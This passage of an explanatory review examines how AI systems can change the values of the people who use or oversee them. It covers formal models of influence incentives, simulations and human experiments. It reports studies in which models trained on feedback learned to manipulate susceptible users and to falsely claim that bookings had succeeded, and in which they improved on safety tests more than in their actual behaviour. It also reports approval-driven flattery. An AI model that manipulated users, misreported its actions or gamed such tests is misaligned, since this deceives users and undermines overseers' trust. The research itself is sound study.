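- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that the person in cognitive state θ gives to that move.

The system's actions can change the person who approves as well as the world, and the same plan can score 4.1 with one reviewer and 6.9 with another.

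A policy is optimal for a given θ if it earns the highest expected total when that version of the person does all the scoring. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal for every version of the person that the system could bring about. Suppose the system's best plan is marked 9 for both privacy and usefulness. Every reviewer scores it 9, whatever her weights, so there is no ambiguity. If the system has only the private plan (9 and 2) and the useful plan (2 and 9), the reviewer who weights privacy at 0.7 prefers the first and the reviewer who weights it at 0.3 prefers the second.

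A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as values. Carroll and colleagues define it this broadly because present methods of learning what people want can't reliably separate the three. A system using these methods may infer that people prefer clickbait because they click on it, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose. The drawback is that the reviewer who learns that a plan uses encryption and the reviewer whose weights have swapped may both count as having a new reward function. A result about reward change in this model can therefore apply to honest teaching as well as manipulation.

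Carroll and colleagues measure influence against what would happen under an inaction policy, which always takes a "no-operation" action. They call the way the person would then develop the *natural reward evolution*. A policy influences the person if it makes any other course of development more or less likely. If the reviewer would have drifted from 0.7 to 0.5 on her own, a system that kept her at 0.7 has influenced her.

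An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. This definition includes side effects, so a system could have an influence incentive without representing the person, as long as the behaviour that scores best happens to change them.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example is Bob, whose system has two options at each step. It can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, which returns him to his original views. The original Bob scores being shown the content at −100, and Bob the conspiracy theorist scores it at +100. In another of the paper's examples, which has the same mathematical structure, doing nothing earns +10 before the change and −100 after it. If we use those figures for Bob, and he scores each step by the views he holds at that step,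 the totals are as follows.

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show the content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Showing the content gives a reward of -100 once and +100 at every later step, so it is the best policy over any horizon longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues call this objective *real-time reward*. Training a recommender system to maximise long-term clicks comes close to it, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

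The two Bobs would rank the outcomes in opposite order. The original Bob would score ten steps of conspiracy content at −1,000 and ten steps of inaction at +100, while Bob the conspiracy theorist would score them at +1,000 and −1,000, respectively.

Carroll and colleagues argue that even if these numbers are right, they show that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if a person's rewards at different times can be added up, and a point means the same to Bob before and after he becomes one. Pettigrew's weighted sum of selves needs a common scale too.

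The critic could also say that the original Bob should object more strongly if the system will run for longer. Over 100 steps, he would have to score the first exposure below −8,900 to make inaction the better policy. But Bob the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

Carroll and colleagues give a more damaging example against real-time reward. A person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20, but they return to their old scores whenever the system leaves them alone. Both versions of this person would rather be left alone, whereas in Bob's case a defender of real-time reward can at least claim to side with one version of him. Over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50, while influencing the person nine times and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The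 best policy under real-time reward therefore overrides the wishes of both versions, because the influenced version gives higher scores.

### Serving the preferences a person started with

One remedy is to let the original Bob do all the scoring. Engineers do something like this when they learn a model of what a person wants and then train a system against that fixed model. A system that maximises this *initial reward* would never show the original Bob any conspiracy content, because he would score every exposure at −100.

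But Bob may already be a conspiracy theorist when the engineers learn what he wants. The system then does best by showing him the content forever. If he recovered his old views and asked it to stop, the best policy would be to convert him again, because the score would still be based on what he wanted as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They also imagine Charlie, who initially approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences might encourage these patterns, even if he would have come to question them.

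Updating the model of Bob every few months may not be enough to free him from conspiracy content, because after months of it he will tell the engineers that he wants it.

More surprisingly, a system that maximizes initial reward can also push a person to change. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike the life and score every further step at −10. By his initial preferences, the assistant should still get him writing and keep him at it, however miserable he becomes. Ignoring changes in a person's preferences doesn't prevent those changes, because the outcome the person wants most may be one that changes their preferences.

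Carroll and colleagues treat the assistant's behaviour as a failure, but Derek's case is less clear than Bob's. Derek wanted to be a poet knowing that it might make him unhappy, and many people admire those who keep going despite being unhappy. Dworkin might say that writing serves Derek's critical interests. The assistant seems most clearly at fault later, when Derek no longer wants to be a poet and it keeps encouraging him because he once wanted to be one.

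A variant of initial reward would correct that later fault. At each step, the system makes a new plan and judges it by the person's present preferences, which is close to what Byrnes proposes for approval-directed agents. This system would encourage Derek while he was still ambitious and stop once he was unhappy. It would leave the original Bob alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system started, it would keep him one, because he would prefer that at every step.

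### Long and short horizons

Bob's system gained from changing him only if it had at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about real-time reward. It covers cases with two versions of a person and no element of chance, in which one action permanently turns the first version into the second. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, every optimal policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough. This is because the reward lost by making the change is fixed, while the gain grows with every step that follows.

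Suppose the reviewer scores one plan a week, and the system can always offer her either the private plan or the useful one. With a weight of 0.7 on privacy, she gives the private plan 6.9 every week. An intensive eight-week programme, during which she scores no plans, would cut that weight to 0.1, and she would then give the useful plan 8.3 every week. Over 26 weeks, the system's total score is 179.4 without the programme and 149.4 with it. Over 52 weeks, the total is 358.8 without it and 365.2 with it. The programme gives the higher total from week 48 onward. As with Pettigrew's weighted sum, only the more extreme programme can raise the total, since the milder one would leave her top score at 6.9.

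The theorem gives no general figure for how long is long enough, and in some cases it could be longer than anybody uses the system. Even so, it suggests the easy safeguard of rewarding systems only for the near future. Researchers disagree about whether this works. A short horizon rules out influence that takes too long to carry out or to produce a net gain, but it also leaves out harms that arrive late. A clickbait headline gets a click today and leaves the reader disillusioned with the site's later recommendations. A system that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait every time, while a longer horizon gives it a reason not to. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding this problem was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

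A longer horizon might stop a system from serving clickbait but give it an incentive to get users addicted, which takes more steps. The incentive to influence people also doesn't always grow or shrink steadily as the horizon lengthens. In one case that Carroll and colleagues construct, influence is possible from a horizon of 2, but the system has an incentive to use it only at horizons from 6 to 15. An engineer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would find no incentive at either.

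It can even be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, picking the one it predicted would lead to the most watching over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if engineers repeatedly deploy such a system and retrain it on the new data, and if its predictions are accurate enough, it will end up behaving like a system that plans the whole session. They admit that real recommenders are messier. Similarly, if the reviewer's company rewarded each proposal according to how satisfied she was a year later, the system would in effect have a one-year horizon, even though it made one proposal at a time. MONA avoids this because its overseer rates each step in advance.

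### Eight ways to decide whose score counts

Carroll and colleagues show that, once somebody has decided whose scores count, it is always possible to include the person's cognitive state in the description of the world and then use an ordinary decision process. Engineers sometimes hope this will solve the problem, but it doesn't help anyone decide whose scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide.

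| Objective | Rule | Appeal | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person scores each step as they are at the time | They are the one living through it | Makes it profitable to turn them into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person scores every step as they are at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Gives earlier versions of the person no say |
| Initial reward | The person scores every step as they were at the start | Seems to remove any gain from changing them | Can lock in bad preferences, and still pushes Derek to become a poet |
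| Natural shifts reward | The versions of the person who would probably exist without the system score each step | Lets preferences develop, so it avoids lock-in | Gives up on helping the person improve on that development, and still pushes Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the system must leave the person's natural development unchanged | Rules out influence entirely | Also rules out welcome influence, and may leave the system little to do |
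| Myopic reward | The person scores only the next step | The system can't profit from later changes | Still favours clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person scores every step | Works well if the choice is right | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still push the person away from the chosen version |
| ParetoUD | The system must do at least as well as inaction by every version's scores, and leave no further gain that would cost no version anything | Harms no version of the person | Often permits only inaction |

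Final reward gives the system the most freedom to influence people. Even with a horizon of a single step, showing Bob the content earns +100, because he does the scoring after it has changed him, while doing nothing earns +10. The system therefore gains by converting him immediately. The test for nudges has the same weakness, since it also relies only on the later self's judgment.

Chatbots may have a mild version of this incentive. Developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare finished replies and training favours the kind they choose. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles final reward if each word of the reply counts as a step, because the rater judges the whole reply after reading it. A reply can then win by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding something. If the whole reply counts as a single step, the training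 looks more like myopic reward. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these analogies rely on simplifying assumptions, so which label fits matters less than whether the reply can affect the rater.

Christiano's agent Arthur could also have either objective. It would have myopic reward if Hugh rates each action in advance, and final reward if he rates it later. These create quite different incentives, although Christiano presents them as two ways of building the same agent.

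Only three of the eight objectives can avoid pushing either Bob or Derek to change. Privileged reward does so if somebody picks the original Bob and the unhappy Derek to do the scoring, but the objective gives no reason to pick them. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD do so by having the system do nothing.

### When every version of the person has a veto

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, and it is the closest of the eight to a requirement of consent. It relies on a property they call *unambiguous desirability*. Let EU_θ(π) be the total reward expected from policy π when the version of the person in cognitive state θ does the scoring. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

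EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ.

In other words, every version of the person that the system could bring about must judge the policy at least as good as having no system. Doing nothing always qualifies, because it is equivalent to having no system. ParetoUD therefore also requires *Pareto efficiency*: no other qualifying policy scores higher with one version of the person without scoring lower with another.

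This rule does allow some influence. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would prefer whichever career they ended up in, but the cook, the teacher and the undecided Taylor all agree that staying stuck is worst. The rule therefore lets the system persuade Taylor either way. It has an advantage over Pettigrew's weighted sum because each version of Taylor only compares two outcomes on its own scale, so nobody has to work out whether a point means the same to the cook as to the teacher.

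In Bob's case, the rule permits only inaction, because every exposure would leave the original Bob worse off. For the same reason, the rule would forbid the reviewer's programme, even if she suspected that her weights were wrong and wanted to take the programme.

It can also forbid ordinary work that changes nobody. Suppose that without the system the company would use a plan marked 6 for privacy and 5 for usefulness, and the system can offer one marked 5 and 9. At a privacy weight of 0.7, the reviewer scores the company's plan 5.7 and the system's plan 6.2. At 0.3 she prefers the system's plan by even more. But suppose the system could also raise her weight to 0.9. At that weight, she would score the company's plan 5.9 and the system's plan 5.4, so the system may not offer its plan, even if it would never raise her weight to 0.9.

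The set Θ contains every version of the reviewer that some policy could bring about, so it presumably grows as systems become more persuasive. A system that could turn the reviewer into almost anyone would need agreement from nearly all of those possible versions. The rule is therefore likely to be strictest for the most capable systems. Erring toward strictness may be right, but it makes the rule a poor guide to what such systems should do. Carroll and colleagues say that if no policy except inaction passes, people should consider whether to build the system at all.

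### What counts as doing nothing?

Both the definition of influence and the rule of unambiguous desirability depend on an inaction policy. Inaction is easy to imagine in Bob's case, since the system just shows him nothing, but a news site has to put something at the top of the page. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction because a recommender based on users' votes would show it by default, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. If the default had been clickbait, a system that switched readers to serious news would have counted as the one influencing them.

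The baseline becomes harder to define once people depend on a system. If the reviewer has worked with hers for five years, switching it off would change her too. Inaction might instead mean that the company had never installed it, but nobody knows what her weights would be in that case.

A bad baseline also makes the rule too permissive. If a patient will die without treatment, every version of the patient may prefer a manipulative treatment to none. The policy then passes, even though an honest doctor could have got the same result by asking. Requiring Pareto efficiency helps only if some version of the patient scores the honest policy higher.

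Carroll and colleagues accept that the inaction policy is hard to define in practice, and say this calls for more caution where it is especially hard. They still find it useful for theoretical analysis. Using it as a baseline makes the word "influence" precise, but whoever chooses the baseline has already made part of the moral judgement.

### Where consent is missing from the model

Nobody in these examples asks for or gives permission. Carroll and colleagues come close to explaining why this matters with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which will energise her. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. When energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

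Diana's situation is mathematically identical to Bob's. Yet many people would think it acceptable for the trainer to nudge Diana but wrong for anyone to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If they are right, no rule based only on the scores and probabilities can give the correct answer in both cases. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right objective may be impossible to identify from the mathematical structure alone.

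Consent could be one difference between the two cases. Suppose Diana, while rested, had asked the trainer to ignore her complaints, and Bob had never asked for anything. The scores could still be the same. Engineers could record her request as part of the state of the world and write an objective that accounts for it, but they would then have to decide which requests count, for how long, and whether Diana can withdraw hers when she is tired. Doctors and philosophers face the same questions when they decide whether consent is valid, and the model doesn't resolve any of them.

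The model also can't directly represent what Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences, because a reward function scores what happens in the world, such as Bob seeing a video, but not a change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future work include such preferences.

The model does show that a system can gain from an overseer's consent, and that the choice of objective affects which changes it gains most from. Under real-time reward, the system gains most from changes that make the reviewer mark more generously. Under final reward, it gains most from changes she will be glad of afterwards. Under initial reward, it gains most from changes that help bring about what she wants now, even if she will regret them as Derek did. In each case, the party that describes the programme to her benefits from her consent.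 This gives her a reason to want someone else to check the description, though it doesn't automatically invalidate her consent, just as a surgeon's fee doesn't automatically invalidate a patient's.

The examples are small, and they show what the best policy would be rather than what a trained system will find. Carroll and colleagues also assume that everyone's reward functions and how they change are known. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the dispute about whose scores count remains even with perfect knowledge. That seems right for the moral problem, but experiments are needed to find out how often real systems act on these incentives.

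They are still cautiously optimistic. People usually find acceptable ways to help friends and relatives whose preferences change, without a theory of which preferences count, and perhaps AI systems could too. But a friend's success is seldom measured by ratings from the person they are helping.

### Assistants that hold people to their past values

Lock-in can also arise without any incentive, because an assistant relies on an old picture of its user. In the Google DeepMind study *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulate 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. Each person's values are a point in a 60-dimensional space, with 40 dimensions shared by the whole society and 20 specific to local groups. Another point, which moves over time, represents the values that best fit current social norms.

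At each step, a person's values change in four ways. The person explores at random, moves towards the values of people they know, and learns from experience, which moves them towards the current norms. Their assistant also pulls them towards its model of what they value. It builds this model from a running average of their past values, so the model is always somewhat out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call the strength of the assistant's pull *alignment strength*. They note that this isn't the standard meaning, and "influence" would be a clearer word.

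Assistants with a stronger pull left people worse off by the study's measure and slowed their recovery after a sudden change in norms. In one run with an extreme shock, people with weakly pulling assistants adapted quickly, while those with strongly pulling assistants stayed badly adapted and kept using them heavily. The simulated people trusted assistants that shared their values, and here both held the same outdated values. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*.

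For one person and norms that move at a steady speed, they derive a formula for how far behind the person falls:

lag = (α + λ) / (λ × *w*)

The lag is in steps, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast the assistant updates its model of the person, and *w* is how fast the person learns from experience. In the simulations, *w* is normally 0.05 and λ is 0.1. Without any pull, the person is 20 steps behind the norms. A pull of 0.1 raises this to 40 steps, and a pull of 0.5 raises it to 120. If an assistant with a pull of 0.5 updates its model five times as fast, the lag falls to 40.

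The effect may be worse if norms depend on what people value. Suppose norms follow people's average values as readily as people follow norms. By the study's equations, norms then move at half the speed they otherwise would, even if the assistants have no pull, and at one-seventh with a pull of 0.5 and the usual rate of updating. People who lag behind the norms slow the norms down, which Tomašev and colleagues call *double stagnation*.

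These results depend heavily on how the study measures welfare. It defines a person's utility as how closely their values, or those of the assistant acting for them, fit current norms. People who are pulled back towards their earlier values will fit moving norms less well, so the main finding follows almost directly from the set-up. "Lock-in" is also a strong word for some of what happens, because in the equations for a single person, anyone who faces one sudden change and then stable norms will eventually catch up, however strong the pull. The study does add an estimate of how the delay depends on the assistant's design, and it finds that faster updating can offset a stronger pull.

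Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish good changes in norms from bad ones. If a society came to accept the erosion of human rights, the people who adapted fastest would score highest. An assistant that held its user to older values might then protect against this. The reviewer's customers, for example, may be relying on her to stay strict about privacy while everyone around her stops caring about it.

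The proposed remedy is *adaptive alignment*, in which the assistant's pull weakens when its user falls behind the norms and returns once the user has caught up. This works well in the simulation because the software has access to the exact norms. A real assistant would have to estimate them, and somebody would have to decide that they were worth adopting. If the reviewer still gave privacy a weight of 0.7 after her industry had moved to 0.3, an adaptive assistant would treat her disagreement as a lag and stop supporting her old standard. It would do this whether her standard was outdated or the industry had been wrong to abandon it.

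## How much do AI systems change people's values in practice?

In Tomašev and colleagues' simulation, each assistant pulled its user's values by an amount the researchers had set. With real people, researchers have to measure the pull. Most of their experiments last minutes and involve ordinary users rather than overseers. The experiments also differ in what they measure, such as how someone rates a single act, what they choose in a dilemma, or how they rank their values on a questionnaire. Only the ranking comes close to what the reviewer's weights represent, a standard she applies to every plan.

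### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again.

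For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change the participant's rating. If the participant had rated an act above 5, it encouraged leniency, for instance by mentioning the pressure on the person who did it. If the rating was below 5, it encouraged strictness, for instance by mentioning foreseeable harm. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. Its instructions were to influence people subtly and never say which way it was steering them. For the other four acts, a second chatbot made small talk, such as asking whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

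About two weeks later, 47 participants rated the acts again. Of these, 26 had originally rated at least one of the discussed acts below 5, so the chatbot had pushed them in both directions. Their average ratings were as follows.

| Acts | Before the chat | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot encouraged strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot encouraged leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
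| Small talk only | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Across all 47, the ratings that the chatbot pushed down fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81.

In this design, regression to the mean can look like persuasion. People's ratings vary a little from day to day, so an unusually high or low rating tends to be followed by one closer to the person's average, even if nobody tries to persuade them. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, which is the way they would have drifted anyway. The steady average for the small-talk acts doesn't rule out this drift, because falling high ratings and rising low ratings could cancel out.

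Teng and colleagues therefore split the small-talk acts into those that participants had first rated above 5 and those they had rated below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly over the five minutes, whereas the ratings of the discussed acts did, which is good evidence that the immediate shifts were real. The evidence for a lasting shift towards leniency is weaker. By the two-week follow-up, ratings of the small-talk acts that started above 5 had also fallen significantly, without any persuasion. Because the persuaded ratings held steady over the same two weeks, Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect of persuasion lasted. But the fall in the small-talk ratings narrowed the gap between the two sets, and their check doesn't establish how much of that gap was left. The shift towards strictness was larger and is harder to explain without persuasion, although the check on it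 involved only about 20 people.

The paper also concludes that participants were unaware of the influence. Its evidence is that they rated the persuasive and small-talk chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. This is indirect evidence at best, since people can notice that a chatbot is steering them and still enjoy the conversation.

Although the paper's title refers to moral values, people can rate an act differently without changing their values. A participant who came to see the manager as under family pressure may have judged the promotion less harshly while applying the same standard as before, as the reviewer does when she corrects a privacy mark. Participants' views on how severely to punish the people in the scenarios changed much less consistently. Teng and colleagues also chose acts that people in a pilot study found moderately immoral, to leave room for ratings to change,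 so firmer convictions might have changed less.

Different judgments on questions the chatbot had never raised would be better evidence that people's standards had changed. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from whatever would produce the best outcome overall. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, judged them again a week later after discussing each one with one of the chatbots, and judged them alone once more two weeks after that. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, so rules and outcomes conflict. In the other half, both count against the act. Researchers can compare a person's answers to the two kinds of dilemma to estimate separately how strongly the person leans towards rules and towards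 outcomes.

Each chatbot moved people towards its own way of reasoning. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how far they leaned towards rules and by 0.98 in how far they leaned towards outcomes. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, but Lyu and colleagues assigned people to the two chatbots at random. Regression to the mean would therefore have affected both groups alike, so it can't easily explain why they moved apart.

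A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group that answered the dilemmas alone. All participants then rated 11 proposed policies, such as mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia, that the chatbots had not promoted. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot, by strengthening people's leaning towards rules, reduced their agreement with 10 of the policies and their willingness to vote for each of the 11. They found no such effect for the outcome-based chatbot.

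This suggests that a standard changed and not only single answers, but the evidence is indirect. The study randomly assigned people to chatbots, but how much each person within a group leaned towards rules wasn't random, so some other trait could explain part of the link between that leaning and their policy views. Participants also rated the policies in the same session, and the effect may not have lasted.

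Both of these experiments used chatbots that discussed reasons, which a listener can at least examine. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five moved participants' judgements whether or not an argument came with it. If an overseer responds to a system's verdicts in this way, asking for its reasons will protect them less than it seems to.

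### Chatbots with instructions not to take sides

A system could try to avoid such influence by laying out the considerations and leaving the decision to the user. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested this with 200 American adults and three real dilemmas from Reddit that each set a person's own interests against other people's. In one, someone had to decide whether to take a better-paid job in another city when their partner liked where they lived. Participants wrote advice on each dilemma and then completed part of a standard values questionnaire.

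Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The chatbots' instructions, which named no values, were to act as a "thinking partner" that never recommends anything. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

Rahman and colleagues measured *personal focus* as the importance a participant gave to values such as achievement and independence, minus the importance given to social values such as tradition and care for others. All four groups started with negative scores, favouring the social values, but the three chatbot groups had positive scores after the conversations. Their scores rose by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the readers' on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. This was mostly because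 they gave more importance to their own success, while their concern for others hardly fell.

By the third dilemma, in the same session of about half an hour, the chatbot groups no longer differed detectably from the readers. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time spent thinking may explain some of the initial shift. How much participants liked or trusted their chatbot didn't predict how far they shifted.

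Teng and Lyu may have found longer-lasting effects because their chatbots promoted a particular view. They also retested participants on cases the participants had already discussed, and people may remember a conclusion after the reasons for it have stopped influencing them. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new questions each time, which is a harder test of whether a value has changed.

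Even a brief shift in values could matter, because an overseer often decides immediately after hearing from the system. Suppose a conversation lowers a reviewer's weight on privacy from 0.7 to 0.65 for 20 minutes. A plan marked 4 for privacy and 7 for usefulness would fail at her usual weight, with a score of 4.9. During those 20 minutes it scores 5.05, so she approves it before her weight recovers.

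### What happens in ordinary conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million real-world conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the team used Claude models to classify the conversations to protect users' privacy. They wanted to know how often a conversation might leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements that aren't authentically their own (which they call *value judgment distortion*), or with actions that don't fit their values.

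Transcripts rarely reveal a person's own values, so the team mainly measured the *potential* for distortion, which exists when users hand their moral judgements to the AI. They found severe potential for value judgement distortion in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. When they counted moderate or severe potential of all three kinds, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1% in those about software development. Users typically asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and accepted a confident verdict, seldom pushing back.

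The team also searched for signs that distortion had actually occurred. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, but no distorted value judgements. Finding none is weak evidence that there were none, because the method depends on users showing within the same conversation that something has gone wrong, for example by expressing regret. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may have regrets they never mention, or may not notice the distortion at all. Someone whose values have changed thoroughly, like the reviewer after her programme, may not regret the change.

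The team also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average where users showed signs of having made judgements or taken actions that weren't true to their values, probably because those signs often included regret. Users chose which conversations to rate and gave one rating to the whole exchange, so the ratings don't show how they would have rated a less directive reply. Still, a developer who trained a model on these ratings could end up rewarding it for taking over people's moral judgements.

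### How the coding rules separate distortion from learning

People also discuss moral questions with a chatbot to learn, and any count of distortion has to exclude these conversations. Sharma and colleagues gave their classifier four levels, with examples.

| Level | What the conversation looks like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The user works out a position while the AI asks questions or offers several perspectives | Over ten messages, a user considers how to help a friend in an abusive relationship, and the AI asks what matters most to them |
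| Mild | The user occasionally asks for a verdict but stays in charge | A user asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates |
| Moderate | The AI regularly acts as judge, or gives one very confident verdict on a major choice | The AI tells a user to obey their parents and study engineering, because art leads to unemployment |
| Severe | The user treats the AI's values as more authoritative than their own | A user asks more than 40 times whether they are a good person |

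The classifier has to take into account how often the user asks for verdicts, how much is at stake, how confident the AI sounds and whether the user objects. It also has to separate value judgements, such as "You deserve better treatment", from factual claims, such as "You're burned out", which could distort the user's beliefs. An AI's own verdict on the character of somebody the user knows counts, but mere agreement with a moral opinion the user has already expressed does not.

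These rules identify who is doing the judging, which is close to Ammann's question of how far a person directs the process, but they don't measure whether anyone's values changed. Most of the conversations in Rahman and colleagues' experiment would probably count as "none", because the chatbots offered considerations and left the decision to the participants, whose priorities shifted anyway. Every conversation in the reviewer's year of open-ended discussions about ethics could also count as "none", and her weight on privacy could still end at 0.3. Conversely, the user who asks 40 times for reassurance may finish with the same values they started with.

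Another gap is that, under the rule about agreement, endorsing everything a user already thinks doesn't count as value judgement distortion. A chatbot that does this may keep the user from reconsidering, which is the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe.

The classifier is also imprecise. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale, one level can be the difference between "none" and "mild" or between "moderate" and "severe". They say their results give a broad picture rather than precise rates.

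### What training on approval produces

The formal account of influence incentives predicts that a system trained on people's approval may learn to influence those people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. The model learned to encourage drug use and theft in users who wanted encouragement, and to tell users it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed.

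In one setting, the simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. The researchers had programmed those who went ahead to enjoy it and to rate the chatbot's later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which led more users to go ahead and so raised its ratings. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, and no human's values were involved, but the model found the incentive without anyone pointing it out.

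When only 2% of the users in the therapy setting were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their personality and behaved well with almost everyone else. The team's remedies had limited success. Extra safety training improved the model's results on safety tests more than it improved its behaviour. Using another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

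A real system often can't tell what a particular user wants to hear. To study this situation, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a model on the emotional reactions of simulated users and varied the share who secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault.

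Before this training, the model told about 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. That figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10 percentage points of approval-seeking users in the training pool, and stayed about the same when the pool had none. After training, the model distinguished posters who were at fault from those who weren't at least as well as before, but it was more likely to side with both groups.

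Asking for honesty hardly helped. The model's endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when their posts ended by asking to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they didn't. An overseer who wants criticism could therefore get a more flattering system because other people in the training pool wanted reassurance. Common tests for flattery largely failed to detect the change. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model information about what each user wanted during training, it behaved more like Williams's model and told at least 96% of the approval-seekers that they were right, whether or not they were at fault.

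Real raters don't always reward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between chatbot replies. In each, people preferred the more agreeable reply in a larger share of comparisons than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points for crowdworkers choosing the more helpful reply, 8.6 for visitors to a public website that compares chatbots, and 1.5 for annotators in five countries recruited for research on differences in values.

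The groups differed more when a user had made a wrong moral claim. The website's visitors then favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points and the crowdworkers by 3.4, while the annotators in five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Preferences for agreement seem to depend heavily on who is rating and what they think the ratings are for. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found pressure towards agreement after training. When they placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points across 14 models.

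Developers often train a second model to predict people's choices and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts inviting the AI to take over a user's beliefs or decisions, generated 32 replies to each, and used the model to score them. Choosing replies by these scores did little to change the rate of disempowering replies, whereas raw thumbs-up ratings might encourage them.

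All these training studies measure what the model does, and a flattering model doesn't necessarily change anyone's values. But Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment on personal conflicts in which talking with a flattering AI made people less willing to repair the relationship.

### People whose job is to judge AI

There is little research on whether AI systems change the judgment of the people who rate or supervise them. The closest experiment is in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), where 410 crowdworkers labeled material in tasks with several defensible answers. Some workers saw labels that a language model had suggested. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but they felt more confident and accepted the suggestions so often that the overall mix of labels changed. Language models scored higher when graded against these labels.

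This is a small version of a system shaping the standard people use to assess it. But the experiment measured labels, and workers might accept a suggestion to save effort, or because it seemed reasonable, without changing their values. It would be more worrying if the workers kept labelling differently after the suggestions stopped.

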